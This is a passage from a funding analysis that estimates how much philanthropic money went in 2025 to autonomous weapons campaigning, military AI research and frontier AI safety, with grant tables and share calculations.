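People employed by other organisations do much of the work on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until March 2021, and delivered its statement at the UN talks in Geneva in April 2018 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group specialising in weapons law, then led the campaign's staff until January 2024. Amnesty International ran a joint petition with the campaign in 2021. All three groups and PAX sit on the campaign's steering committee.

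The campaign's accounts don't show how much of this time it paid for. If an organisation pays a researcher from its general budget, no grant database will link the salary to autonomous weapons, and even the organisation's own accounts may show only a total for research or advocacy.

Mines Action Canada's accounts list 203,006 for personnel in the year to March 2025, separately from its spending on Stop Killer Robots. That year its executive director attended a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna and lobbied for a UN resolution on them in New York. She also worked on landmines and explosive weapons, so only part of the personnel cost counts as spending on autonomous weapons. If that part were a tenth, it would add about 20,000 to the total.

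For a larger organisation, one can estimate the hidden spending from the number of staff and the cost of each post:

H = (n × c − r) × p

Here n is the number of full-time-equivalent posts devoted to autonomous weapons, c is the yearly cost of a post, r is any money the campaign has already paid towards that work, and p is the share of the organisation's general budget that comes from philanthropy. Subtracting r avoids counting the campaign's money twice, and multiplying by p removes government funding.

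The campaign's statement for the year to March 2021 gives a rough value for c. The outreach team cost $380,578. The outreach manager, media manager and project officer seem to have worked the whole year, and a government relations manager joined in September, which makes about 3.6 posts at $106,000 each. If that sum also paid for the coordinator, the cost falls to $83,000 per post. It may also include two short-term consultants. Indirect costs added another 12% across the campaign's programmes, and salaries have presumably risen since, so $120,000 per post seems a fair middle value for 2025.

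Suppose an organisation has one person working on autonomous weapons full-time and another half-time. At $120,000 per full-time post, the work costs $180,000. If the campaign contributed $30,000 of that and philanthropy supplies 80% of the general budget, the hidden philanthropic spending is ($180,000 − $30,000) × 0.8, or $120,000.

The next table applies the method to the four organisations. The numbers of posts are invented to show the calculation. For simplicity, r is zero and p is one throughout.

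| Invented full-time posts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Amnesty International | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Article 36 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| PAX | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All four | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Assumed cost per post | $90,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Hidden spending | $135,000 | $540,000 | $1,200,000 |

The high case is nine times the low one, and most of the difference comes from the number of posts. Staff lists and report bylines would narrow the range somewhat, but job titles don't show how people divide their time. An arms adviser at Human Rights Watch may spend one month on autonomous weapons and the next on cluster munitions, and PAX has also published on decision-support systems, which count as military AI. Four short emails asking how many days people spent on autonomous weapons in 2025 would improve the estimate far more than a better salary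 figure.

Gifts for the campaign can also pass through the accounts of a member, Human Rights Watch, which is the fiscal sponsor of the campaign's charitable programme and accepts tax-deductible gifts on its behalf. These gifts should count once, under the campaign. When the campaign last itemised them, in the year to March 2021, they came to less than $700 in online donations.

### The Future of Life Institute

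The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it spent $46.2 million. It gave $26.7 million of this in grants to other charities and spent $17.6 million on its own programmes, including campaigns. The rest was management costs.

Neither the grants nor the programmes have a separate line for autonomous weapons. The accounts divide programme spending by type of cost: $5.8 million for marketing and communications, $4.5 million for payroll, $3.9 million for legal and professional services, and smaller amounts for contracts, travel and events. Videos about autonomous weapons and superintelligence would therefore both be counted under marketing and communications.

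A database of grants leaves out all $17.6 million, because the institute spent that money itself. Leaving out staff costs makes little difference for a pure grantmaker, but here it excludes about two-fifths of the programme spending and probably most of the institute's direct campaigning.

Databases can miss the institute's grants as well. Manifund counts $7.08 million, about a quarter of the $26.7 million in grants shown in the audited accounts. The accounts don't list recipients, so the reason for the gap isn't clear. Some of the money may have gone to sister organisations, such as Future of Life Europe or the Future of Life Foundation, which may pass it on or spend it themselves. The institute shares costs with some of these organisations, and at the end of 2025 they owed it $1.1 million for payroll and other expenses it had paid for them. Adding up the accounts of all the related organisations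 could therefore count the same salaries twice. It could also count income twice, since $45.2 million of the institute's income came from another related organisation, the Lightcone Foundation.

Without a breakdown by subject, we can only calculate what different shares for autonomous weapons would amount to. Of the institute's own programme spending, 1% would be $176,000, 5% would be $880,000, and 10% would be $1.76 million, more than Stop Killer Robots spent in the whole year. The accounts give no reason to prefer any of these shares. A share far above 10% is hard to believe because the institute's stated purpose is much wider than weapons, but even a minor programme at an organisation this size could spend as much as the main international campaign.

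The total for 2025 is about $1.7 million using the low figures for the campaign, the four members and the institute's own programmes, and about $4.6 million using the high figures. Both totals exclude any institute grants for work on autonomous weapons, as well as universities and smaller groups outside the campaign's accounts, so the true total could be above $4.6 million.

### The campaign's wider remit

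In 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its work from autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, says it did so because these technologies are spreading rapidly, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons remains the main goal. The campaign still spent much of the year on the UN talks, but it also published an interview about the Israeli decision-support systems Lavender and Habsora, and its youth network contributed to a UN report on military AI in general.

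The budgets before and after this change are not directly comparable. Up to March 2025, it is reasonable to count the whole budget under autonomous weapons, although some of the work went beyond them. A campaign on "digital dehumanisation" that began in 2022 also dealt with facial recognition by police, and one of the small grants in the year to March 2025 helped to pay for a Finnish paper that covered military AI as well as autonomous weapons. After the change, some of the money is intended for work on military AI and belongs in that category.

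The 2025 statement gives little basis for dividing the budget between autonomous weapons and military AI. The lines that name particular UN meetings add up to CHF 21,793, less than 5% of running costs, and the large lines for media, staff and research could cover either subject. Since the treaty is still the main goal, it seems fair to assign 75% to 100% of the 2025 budget to autonomous weapons. At 75%, about $340,000 of the $1.37 million would count toward military AI.

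The effect on later years could be larger. If the campaign spent the same amount in 2026 but devoted a third of it to work on decision-support systems, funding for work on autonomous weapons would appear to fall by a third even though no donor had given less. Anyone continuing the series should ask the campaign for a split by subject or show its whole budget alongside the divided figures.

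## How much goes to other work on military AI

In 2025 donors committed at least $900,000 to work whose main subject is military AI other than autonomous weapons. This figure comes from two grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation with a long-standing programme on nuclear security. The true total is almost certainly higher, because much of the money is part of programmes on nuclear weapons, US–China relations or technology policy, and funders rarely say how much of a grant concerns AI.

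### What donors pay for

Some grants pay for research on escalation, the growth of a crisis or small clash into a larger war. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that AI leaves less time for human judgement, and that commanders might rely on its recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Researchers call trusting a machine's output too readily "automation bias". It may be hardest to correct when the software is usually right, because officers then get little practice at overruling it.

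The Global Challenges Foundation sees the most serious long-term risk in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. If software in the early warning systems, which watch for incoming missiles, mistook a harmless rocket launch for an attack, a president might have only minutes to discover the error. Longview Philanthropy has paid the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, to study AI in NC3 and run wargames about it, according to the institute's *IST launching new initiative with support from Longview Philanthropy*. Longview provided more money for the project after a workshop in April 2025, as the institute announced in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*.

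Donors also pay for unofficial talks between people from rival states. In Track II talks, retired officials, academics and other experts meet without speaking for their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. Both can continue when official diplomacy has stopped, and participants can try out ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose.

Confidence-building measures are agreed steps that lower the risk of misreading an opponent, usually without removing either side's weapons. CNAS (2021) gives two examples. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft that met at sea. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let member states fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory.

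Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a small grant for this kind of work, the $100,000 that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave CNAS in 2023 to explore an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. A fund run by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors, added another $100,000 for a workshop to test the ideas.

The draft paper for the workshop covered air and sea operations in a US–China confrontation five to 15 years ahead. It examined existing agreements clause by clause. For example, the definition of "military vessel" in a 2014 memorandum between the two countries refers to other rules and seems to exclude vessels without a crew. The two navies could therefore both observe the memorandum and still disagree about how to treat an uncrewed ship.

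Participants discussed several measures. States could tell each other where they had deployed autonomous systems, set up a hotline, keep such systems out of certain areas, or declare that their armed systems would never fire first. The participants then played out a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, with each group assuming that different measures were already in force. According to Founders Pledge, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Nobody can check this, but it suggests the field was very small.

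This grant also shows how hard it is to separate military AI from autonomous weapons. The project covered all uncrewed systems, including remotely piloted drones, because an opponent can't tell from a distance whether a person or software is in control. Part of the $200,000 clearly belongs under autonomous weapons, but the published account doesn't show exactly how much.

### The case for strategic risks

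The most direct claim about funding in this area comes from a 2022 Founders Pledge report by Christian Ruhl, who also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum that May as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. Ruhl argues that the greatest dangers are strategic, meaning they affect the chance of war between major powers, nuclear war or an accident with very advanced AI. Faster decisions, automation bias and more complicated systems could make a crisis harder to control, and military competition could encourage states to neglect the safety of AI in general.

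According to the Founders Pledge summary, the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian issues, and the few people who study risks beyond "slaughterbots" (small drones that hunt people) receive "even less funding". The summary supports this only by citing a shortage of talent and room for more funding, so the claim is best read as the judgement of someone who knew the field well.

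Ruhl's categories also differ from the areas used in this report. He compares humanitarian work with strategic work, which includes work on how autonomous weapons affect nuclear stability. Ruhl would count a study of whether drone swarms could threaten missile submarines as strategic work, although its subject is autonomous weapons. His claim could therefore be true even if military AI, as defined in this report, received more money than autonomous weapons.

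He advises donors to focus on strategic risks and to work with the states most likely to build and use these systems, perhaps starting with talks between two countries. He considers a treaty ban less tractable than research and confidence-building measures, which he says have a track record with militarily useful technologies. One difficulty with a ban, in his view, is that the line between automated and autonomous systems is blurry.

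This argument is strongest for a crisis between nuclear powers. Washington and Beijing have reasons to avoid an accidental war even while both keep building the weapons, so they might agree on a hotline long before a ban. The argument is weaker if the main concern is civilians in wars like those in Gaza and Ukraine. A promise to share data about drone patrols wouldn't protect someone a targeting system had misidentified as a fighter. A donor could accept everything Ruhl says about strategic risk and still fund the treaty campaign for humanitarian reasons.

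People who care mainly about advanced AI may also have a practical reason to support this work. Founders Pledge suggests that policymakers may find military AI easier to engage with than AI safety in general, because it is obviously relevant to national security. Participants at the CNAS workshop did discuss frontier models at times.

### Founders Pledge returns to the subject

Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, by its research lead Matt Lerner, reviews what happened in the four years after the 2022 report. Some of the report's forecasts came close. The report cited a forecast about whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, which resolved as "no", and an estimate that AI could push the cost of killing a person in war below $400. Lerner puts the current figure for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000 per Russian soldier killed, though the comparison is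 loose because human pilots still fly many of those drones.

Lerner writes that AI has greatly sped up target selection, citing Israel's use of it in Gaza, and that the report's prediction of dangerously fast decisions may already have come true in US operations in Iran. The biggest change is that Founders Pledge, which in 2022 thought such weapons would arrive soon, now treats them as a permanent part of war.

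Its recommendations have changed much less. Lerner still favours talks between Chinese and American representatives and research on controlling nuclear escalation. He describes the costs as mundane, such as conference rooms for the talks and payments that free professors from teaching. But he doesn't repeat the claim that strategic work gets less money, or give any grant amounts, so readers can't tell from the follow-up whether the claim still holds.

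Founders Pledge claims some credit for results. It funded US–China dialogues on AI before Presidents Biden and Xi publicly agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launches. The US wrote a similar position into law a few weeks later. The dialogues may have helped, but their timing alone doesn't show that they did, because both governments had their own reasons to want human control.

### Ten grants from one fund

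The fund behind the CNAS workshop granted $1,676,315 to ten recipients in 2025, for work on all kinds of global catastrophe, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. The amounts below are rounded, and the last column sorts the grants by subject.

| Recipient | Amount | What the grant pays for | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on ending a nuclear war once it has begun | Mainly nuclear |
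| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy | Nuclear |
| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI governance in Northeast Asia | Frontier AI safety |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity | Frontier AI safety |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government expertise on AI and biosecurity | Frontier AI safety |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on very advanced AI | Frontier AI safety |
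| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI | Frontier AI safety |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI | Frontier AI safety or military AI |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Wider use of US–China talks on advanced AI | Frontier AI safety |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Talks among nuclear decision-makers | Nuclear |

Seven of the ten grants, worth $990,000 or about 59% of the fund's giving, are mainly about AI. Six of those are mostly about frontier models and their misuse, so only the seventh, $100,000 for the academy, could plausibly count as a military AI grant. It would count only partly, because the new teaching covers AI safety as well as arms control for AI. The large nuclear grant also covers the possible effects of AI agents and AI-enabled negotiation, though these seem to be a small part of the project.

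The stated topics of the talks between American and Chinese security experts are mostly advanced AI and biological risks, though the titles suggest military AI and some participants may well raise it. An analyst with the agendas might reclassify part of the money. The $50,000 grant for Brookings and Hoover would be a good one to check first, since their dialogue deals with AI and national security.

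The fund also received $8.25 million in donations during 2025, nearly five times what it granted. Counting those donations as that year's funding would greatly overstate what its recipients had to spend. Most of the money was still in the fund in December and could go to work on any catastrophic risk.

### Carnegie and the other nuclear funders

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (October 2025) announced seven grants. Carnegie had asked for proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risk, especially in space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology. Only one of the seven grant descriptions mentions AI. Under that grant, the Arms Control Association received $500,000, with two partner organisations, to develop safety recommendations for AI and nuclear operations.

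Two of the other grants concern space. The remaining four, worth $500,000 each, deal with "emerging and disruptive technologies" or something very similar. One goes to the Rhode Island School of Design to study how such technologies affect nuclear decisions in a crisis, in which AI probably plays an important part. Another goes to the Federation of American Scientists to study threats to mobile missile launchers and submarines, where better sensors might matter as much as AI. Carnegie named four fields of technology, so one could count a quarter of each grant as AI work. That would add $500,000 to military AI, but the descriptions give no more support for a quarter than for a tenth or a half.

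A list of grants that Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) published a few weeks earlier shows how little of the foundation's money goes to this work. The board approved 94 grants worth $63.2 million at its September meeting, and less than 1% of that went to the Arms Control Association. The same list includes $900,000 to build AI capacity in African universities. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" would find both grants, though the larger one has nothing to do with war.

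Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 more grants. One of them, $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology for a training programme, is clearly about AI. According to Carnegie's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* page, many nuclear experts lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control. The programme will take 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year and include intensive courses in Silicon Valley. The grant covers two years, so it comes to about $6,700 to $8,000 per person.

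Carnegie announced this grant in January 2026 but dates it 11 December 2025, so it belongs in a count of 2025 commitments. Counting by press release date would wrongly put it in 2026.

Another grant in the January list mentions AI but isn't about it. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, will use $450,000 to build a simulation in which AI agents model how conflicts escalate. The researchers are using AI as a tool to study the danger of nuclear war, so the grant shouldn't count.

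Sorting grants by recipient also fails for the Institute for Security and Technology. It has received money from Founders Pledge for talks on very advanced AI, from Carnegie for training nuclear specialists, and from Longview for studying AI in nuclear command. The first grant belongs under frontier AI safety and the other two under military AI.

Eight of Carnegie's 20 grants were part of a joint effort with other funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. It launched with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its members include Longview, Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens, and the Global Challenges Foundation joined later. The consortium's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 awards totalling $5.44 million.

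Judging by their titles, none of the 12 grants is mainly about military AI. The closest is a $385,000 grant to Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, for confidence-building measures between the US and China. The grant's title also mentions the risks of emerging technologies, so some of the work may well be about AI.

The consortium's $5.44 million includes $2.985 million that Carnegie also counts in its own $8.2 million. Adding the two announced totals gives about $13.7 million, but the funders awarded only about $10.7 million. The $40,000 grant from Founders Pledge to Inter Mediate also appears in the consortium's list. These overlaps barely affect the count for military AI because the grants involved have little or no AI content, but they would distort any estimate that applied a percentage to the nuclear totals.

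Longview's nuclear work has moved towards AI. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* reports that the programme began in December 2021 and that its only initial grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks. It gives no sign that the grant was for work on AI. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page now describes a particular focus on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, including AI-enabled targeting. The page doesn't break down spending by subject, so it can't be used to work out how much Longview spends on this area.

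The page suggests that nuclear projects could use more money. The consortium's first round funded $5.4 million of the more than $68 million in proposals that the funders considered promising, or about 8%. Some of the rejected projects presumably concerned AI, but funding requests may overstate the need, and a promising proposal may still be worse than the ones that won.

The MacArthur Foundation was also a major nuclear funder, but it has left the field and adds nothing to the 2025 count. Carnegie now calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security, so if it dropped AI from its next call for proposals, most of the identifiable money for military AI could disappear.

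### Why the total is so uncertain

Few funders have a programme called "military AI". A foundation concerned about nuclear war may fund research on AI in early warning as one of many projects, while a technology programme may fund similar research because the research involves AI. The peace foundations' own index has no category for AI, and the large general grants to CNAS and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cover many subjects. Finding the relevant money therefore requires reading individual project descriptions.

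Some grants have no description. The Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) page lists a recommended grant of $350,000, published in July 2025, and names the person leading the work, but doesn't state a purpose. The grant could plausibly relate to military AI because the institute focuses on AI, but the institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so the grant can't be counted as military AI funding without more information.

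It can also be unclear who is giving. The consortium has an anonymous donor, and each member makes its own grant decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. Ten of the 12 awards list unnamed "other funders" among their supporters. The awards are public, but anyone who tried to reconstruct them from each donor's records would miss part of the money. Longview Philanthropy's grants can come directly from donors or from any of its three funds, according to its account of how it makes grants. The study of AI in nuclear command seems to belong to its nuclear programme, so a search of its AI grants alone might miss it.

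UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) describes the institute, which does disarmament research for the UN, as voluntarily funded. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) lists nine governments, including those of France, Germany and the Republic of Korea, and one company, Microsoft, as supporters of its AI work. Neither government grants nor company support counts as philanthropy here, so UNIDIR may do a lot of relevant research while adding nothing to the total, unless foundations contribute through its core budget.

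SIPRI works on the same questions. Its chapter on *Artificial intelligence and international security* cites a study it published in 2020 on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk. The Swedish government provides a large part of SIPRI's funding, and other governments and foundations pay for particular projects, so only the part of its AI budget that comes from foundations should count as philanthropic. To measure that part for military AI, SIPRI would have to say which of its staff worked on the subject and who paid them.

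The treaty campaign adds to the uncertainty, because up to about $340,000 of Stop Killer Robots' 2025 spending might belong under military AI. An analyst who counts that money here has to subtract it from the autonomous weapons total.

### A floor for 2025

The next table lists the grants from 2025 or the January 2026 round that have known amounts and might concern military AI. It shows the full value of each grant, including any part for work on other subjects.

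| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Clearly military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | Carnegie | $500,000 | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Carnegie | $400,000 | Yes |
| Four projects on emerging technologies | Carnegie | $2,000,000 | In part, probably |
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | Founders Pledge | $400,000 | In small part |
| Perry World House | Consortium members | $385,000 | In part, possibly |
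| Peace Research and Education Program | Future of Life Institute | $350,000 | Unknown |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Founders Pledge | $100,000 | In part |

The two clear grants add up to $900,000. Counting every doubtful grant in full would raise the total to about $4.1 million, but would also count a good deal of nuclear weapons work as AI work. The total could be higher than $4.1 million, because the amounts of Longview's two grants for research on nuclear command are unknown and other funders may have made grants that don't appear here.

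Both clear grants last 24 months, so together they come to $450,000 a year if spread evenly, about a third of what Stop Killer Robots spent in 2025. This is consistent with Ruhl's view that strategic work gets less money but doesn't confirm it, since a single large grant could change the comparison. If CNAS spent a fifth of its $8.3 million, three-year grant on military processes, that would add about $550,000 a year. The $900,000 is the minimum committed in 2025, and the real figure could be several times as high.

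## Calculating the three shares

Frontier AI safety received an estimated 97.5% to 99.6% of the money that donors gave to the three areas in 2025. Autonomous weapons and military AI together received the other 0.4% to 2.5%. No funder or database has published these shares. They are original calculations from figures that funders and recipients reported separately, and several steps rest on guesses.

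### The quick comparison and its faults

The fastest way to compare the areas is to set the roughly $566 million for frontier AI safety against the CHF 1,199,228 that Stop Killer Robots took in from August to December 2025. That amount is $1.44 million at the 2025 average rate of 0.8305 Swiss francs to the dollar, as given in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*. On this basis, frontier AI safety got about 390 times as much as the campaign, which received 0.25% of the combined total.

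The choice of exchange rate hardly matters. The franc was worth more late in the year, when the rate averaged 0.80 francs per dollar from August to December, according to *Swiss Francs to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate* (2026) from the public economic database FRED. Using that average raises the campaign's income to $1.50 million and lowers the ratio to about 380.

The difference in periods matters more, because the campaign's income covers five months and the funding it is compared with covers twelve. Multiplying the campaign's income by 12/5 gives $3.6 million, or 0.6% of the new total. This probably overcorrects, because some of the income may be reserves from earlier years, and the campaign spent much less than it took in.

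The comparison also sets one organisation, Stop Killer Robots, against a whole field. Comparing it with a single frontier safety group, such as FAR.AI, would be fairer. FAR.AI's grant from Coefficient Giving averages $9.6 million a year over three years, about seven times what Stop Killer Robots spent in 2025. That is still a big gap, but most of the 390-to-one ratio comes from the number of organisations on the frontier side.

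The figure for autonomous weapons would be higher if it included the staff time that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others pay for themselves, and whatever the Future of Life Institute spends on the issue. Some of the campaign's grants may come from governments, since the accounts don't name their source, and removing that money would lower the figure. The comparison also leaves out military AI.

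### Putting the areas on one basis

A better estimate uses a single year, calendar 2025, and a single currency, US dollars. It counts commitments where funders publish them and recipients' spending elsewhere. Commitments are the only practical measure for frontier AI safety and for foundations like Carnegie, but the best evidence for autonomous weapons is what recipients spent. Mixing the two measures could distort the shares, so a separate test below checks for this.

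At the Federal Reserve's 2025 average of 1.3973 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the estimated January to July costs of the campaign's Canadian host come to $0.77 million. The rounder rate used earlier gives the same figure, so the campaign's spending for the year stays at $1.37 million.

For frontier AI safety, the averages in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* suggest that about $4.8 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to causes other than AI. Subtracting that and the $1.75 million that appears in two rows of Manifund's table leaves $559 million. Also subtracting the $85 million from Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund gives the earlier figure of $474 million. The middle case below keeps half of that $85 million.

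An organisation can appear in two areas without double counting. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute's largest grant in 2025 was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The center is also a partner in Carnegie Corporation of New York's $500,000 grant on AI and nuclear operations. The grants came from different donors, so the first can count under frontier AI safety and the second under military AI.

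For mixed grants, the middle case uses these fractions:

| Grant or budget | Part counted as military AI | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's two clear grants | All | $0.90 million |
| Carnegie's four grants on emerging technologies | A quarter | $0.50 million |
| CNAS, $8.3 million over three years | A fifth of one year's money | $0.55 million |
| Stop Killer Robots' spending | An eighth | $0.17 million |
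| Perry World House | A quarter | $0.10 million |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Half | $0.05 million |
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | A tenth | $0.04 million |
| Total | | $2.31 million |

Only the top row is well supported. The calculation includes a quarter of the four Carnegie grants because Carnegie's call for proposals covered four fields of technology, and an eighth of the campaign's budget because that is halfway between none and a quarter. The CNAS grant follows a three-year grant from July 2022, so it probably began in or near 2025, but counting one year's money seems safer than counting all three. The Future of Life Institute's $350,000 grant with no stated purpose counts as zero.

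The middle case for autonomous weapons is $2.6 million. This is the campaign's spending, plus $0.54 million for staff at member organisations and 5% of the Future of Life Institute's programme spending, minus the $0.17 million in the table. The staff figure and the 5% are placeholders for numbers that only those organisations could supply.

Here are the results, with a case on either side that pushes every doubtful choice in the same direction:

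| | Least for the two military areas | Middle | Most for the two military areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety | $600 million (99.6%) | $516 million (99.1%) | $471 million (97.5%) |
| Autonomous weapons | $1.7 million (0.3%) | $2.6 million (0.5%) | $4.6 million (1.0%) |
| Military AI | $0.9 million (0.1%) | $2.3 million (0.4%) | $7.5 million (1.5%) |

The right-hand column counts every doubtful military AI grant in full and moves two-fifths of the CNAS grant from frontier AI safety to military AI. The left-hand column counts only the two clear Carnegie grants as military AI and uses the top of the range for frontier AI safety.

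Autonomous weapons receive a larger share than military AI in two of the three columns and a smaller share in the other. The gap in the middle column is about $300,000, which is less than the Future of Life Institute grant that the estimate left out.

### How much money would be missing

Missing grants are a bigger worry than wrong fractions, because no column in the table can include a grant that nobody has found. One way to deal with this is to turn the question round and ask how much money the two military areas would need, together, to reach a given share. If F is the money for frontier AI safety and s is the share in question, the amount needed is:

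M = F × s / (1 − s)

For a 5% share with F at $566 million, M is $566 million × 0.05 / 0.95, or about $30 million. This is slightly more than 5% of $566 million because M also adds to the total.

The best-documented money for autonomous weapons and military AI totals about $2.3 million, made up of the campaign's $1.37 million and Carnegie's two clear grants. The next table shows how much money each share would require, and how much of that would have to be in addition to the $2.3 million. It uses both the full frontier total and $481 million, which is that total without the Opportunities Fund.

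| Combined share | Needed, with $566 million | Of which uncounted | Needed, with $481 million | Of which uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.7 million | $3.4 million | $4.9 million | $2.6 million |
| 5% | $30 million | $28 million | $25 million | $23 million |
| 10% | $63 million | $61 million | $53 million | $51 million |

The documented money alone comes to 0.4% or 0.5%, below all of these thresholds. But 1% is quite possible, because the missing $3 million or so could easily consist of staff time at the campaign's members, the Future of Life Institute's own work and parts of a few think-tank grants. The middle case, at $4.9 million, just reaches the lower of the two 1% thresholds but not the higher one.

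A 5% share for the two military areas is much harder to believe. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given the field about $180 million since 1983, or roughly $4 million a year before adjusting for inflation. To reach 5%, the two military areas would need about six times that in uncounted money, all of it for AI or autonomous weapons.

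Autonomous weapons and military AI stay below 5% of the total even when their funding is deliberately overcounted. All the nuclear grants in Carnegie's two rounds and the first round of its consortium come to $13.9 million after removing overlap, though most have little to do with AI. Counting all of them as military AI, and adding the high figures for everything else in the two areas, gives about $23 million. That is 4.6% of the total when using the lower figure for frontier AI safety.

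Unofficial talks between rival powers may account for some uncounted money. Founders Pledge estimates that such programmes involving the US receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy, on all subjects. It recommends that donors fund this work, so it has some reason to stress how little there is, but its estimate roughly fits the $640,000 or so that its own fund gave for such talks in 2025. Some of the nuclear talks may also touch on military AI, since Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists weaknesses in command and control among the topics they allow experts to discuss. Adding the full $4 million to the right-hand column above would still leave the two areas at about 3.3%.

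To reach 10%, the uncounted money would have to exceed the $48.1 million that peace foundations gave for all nuclear issues in 2017. An anonymous donor could in principle have given that much, but the recipients would have had to spend it without anyone noticing a field twenty times bigger than the visible one. Frontier AI safety also has undisclosed donors, and counting their money would raise the thresholds.

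### Moving one $50 million grant

The thresholds assume that the missing money is new. It might instead already be in the frontier total, under the wrong label. Suppose a funder made a $50 million grant to a security think tank, an analyst put it under frontier AI safety, and the think tank spent all of it on military AI. Starting from the documented money, correcting the mistake changes the shares like this:

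| | Frontier AI safety | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $566 million, before | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $566 million, after | 90.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| $481 million, before | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| $481 million, after | 89.2% | 0.3% | 10.5% |

Military AI funding grows by a factor of 57, while frontier AI safety funding falls by only about a tenth. A single analyst's decision would affect the 2025 military AI total more than everything else known about that funding.

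A grant like this launched CSET in 2019 with $55 million, but there is no sign of one in 2025. The biggest known frontier grants that year went to Redwood Research, FAR.AI and BlueDot, none of which is a military think tank. Coefficient Giving writes that 2026 was when it made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, so very large grants of any kind were still unusual in 2025. On the two fund pages that Manifund uses, the average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. Reaching $50 million would take 28 grants of that size, all spent entirely on military AI.

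Many small errors could have a similar effect. If 5% of the $566 million actually paid for work on military AI, about $28 million would move to that area, and the two military areas would reach 5.4% of the total. This could happen if a quarter of the frontier money went to policy and a fifth of that policy work was military, the fraction suggested by one reading of the CNAS project. Funders don't publish enough about their policy grants to rule this out. But a fifth seems high for policy groups in general, because CNAS is a national security think tank and many other groups work on company rules or legislation. The best way to settle this would be to read the descriptions of Coefficient's policy grants, starting with the largest.

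### Which conclusions hold

Frontier AI safety received most of the money under every assumption tried here. The mismatch between commitments and spending could have a large effect, but not enough to change that result. If Coefficient Giving spread each year's commitments evenly over three years, its spending in 2025 would be a third of its combined commitments for 2025 ($351 million), 2024 ($168 million) and 2023 (roughly $46 million, according to an earlier overview). That is about $188 million, a little over half of what it committed in 2025.

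A harsh test is to halve the frontier total and leave the other two areas unchanged. In the column most favourable to the military areas, this raises their combined share from 2.5% to 4.9%. Moving the hypothetical $50 million grant as well raises it to 25%. Even after four or five unlikely assumptions, frontier AI safety would still have three-quarters of the money.

The conclusion that the two military areas got less than 5% is weaker. It holds for all the money anyone has identified, including the deliberately bad count of nuclear grants, but it fails if a lot of the frontier money is mislabeled. It is unclear whether the two areas got more or less than 1%, or which of them got more, since an extra half-million dollars could reverse their order.

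### One year or a trend

The evidence supports shares for 2025 only. Measuring a trend would require comparable figures for all three areas across several years, and these aren't available for military AI.

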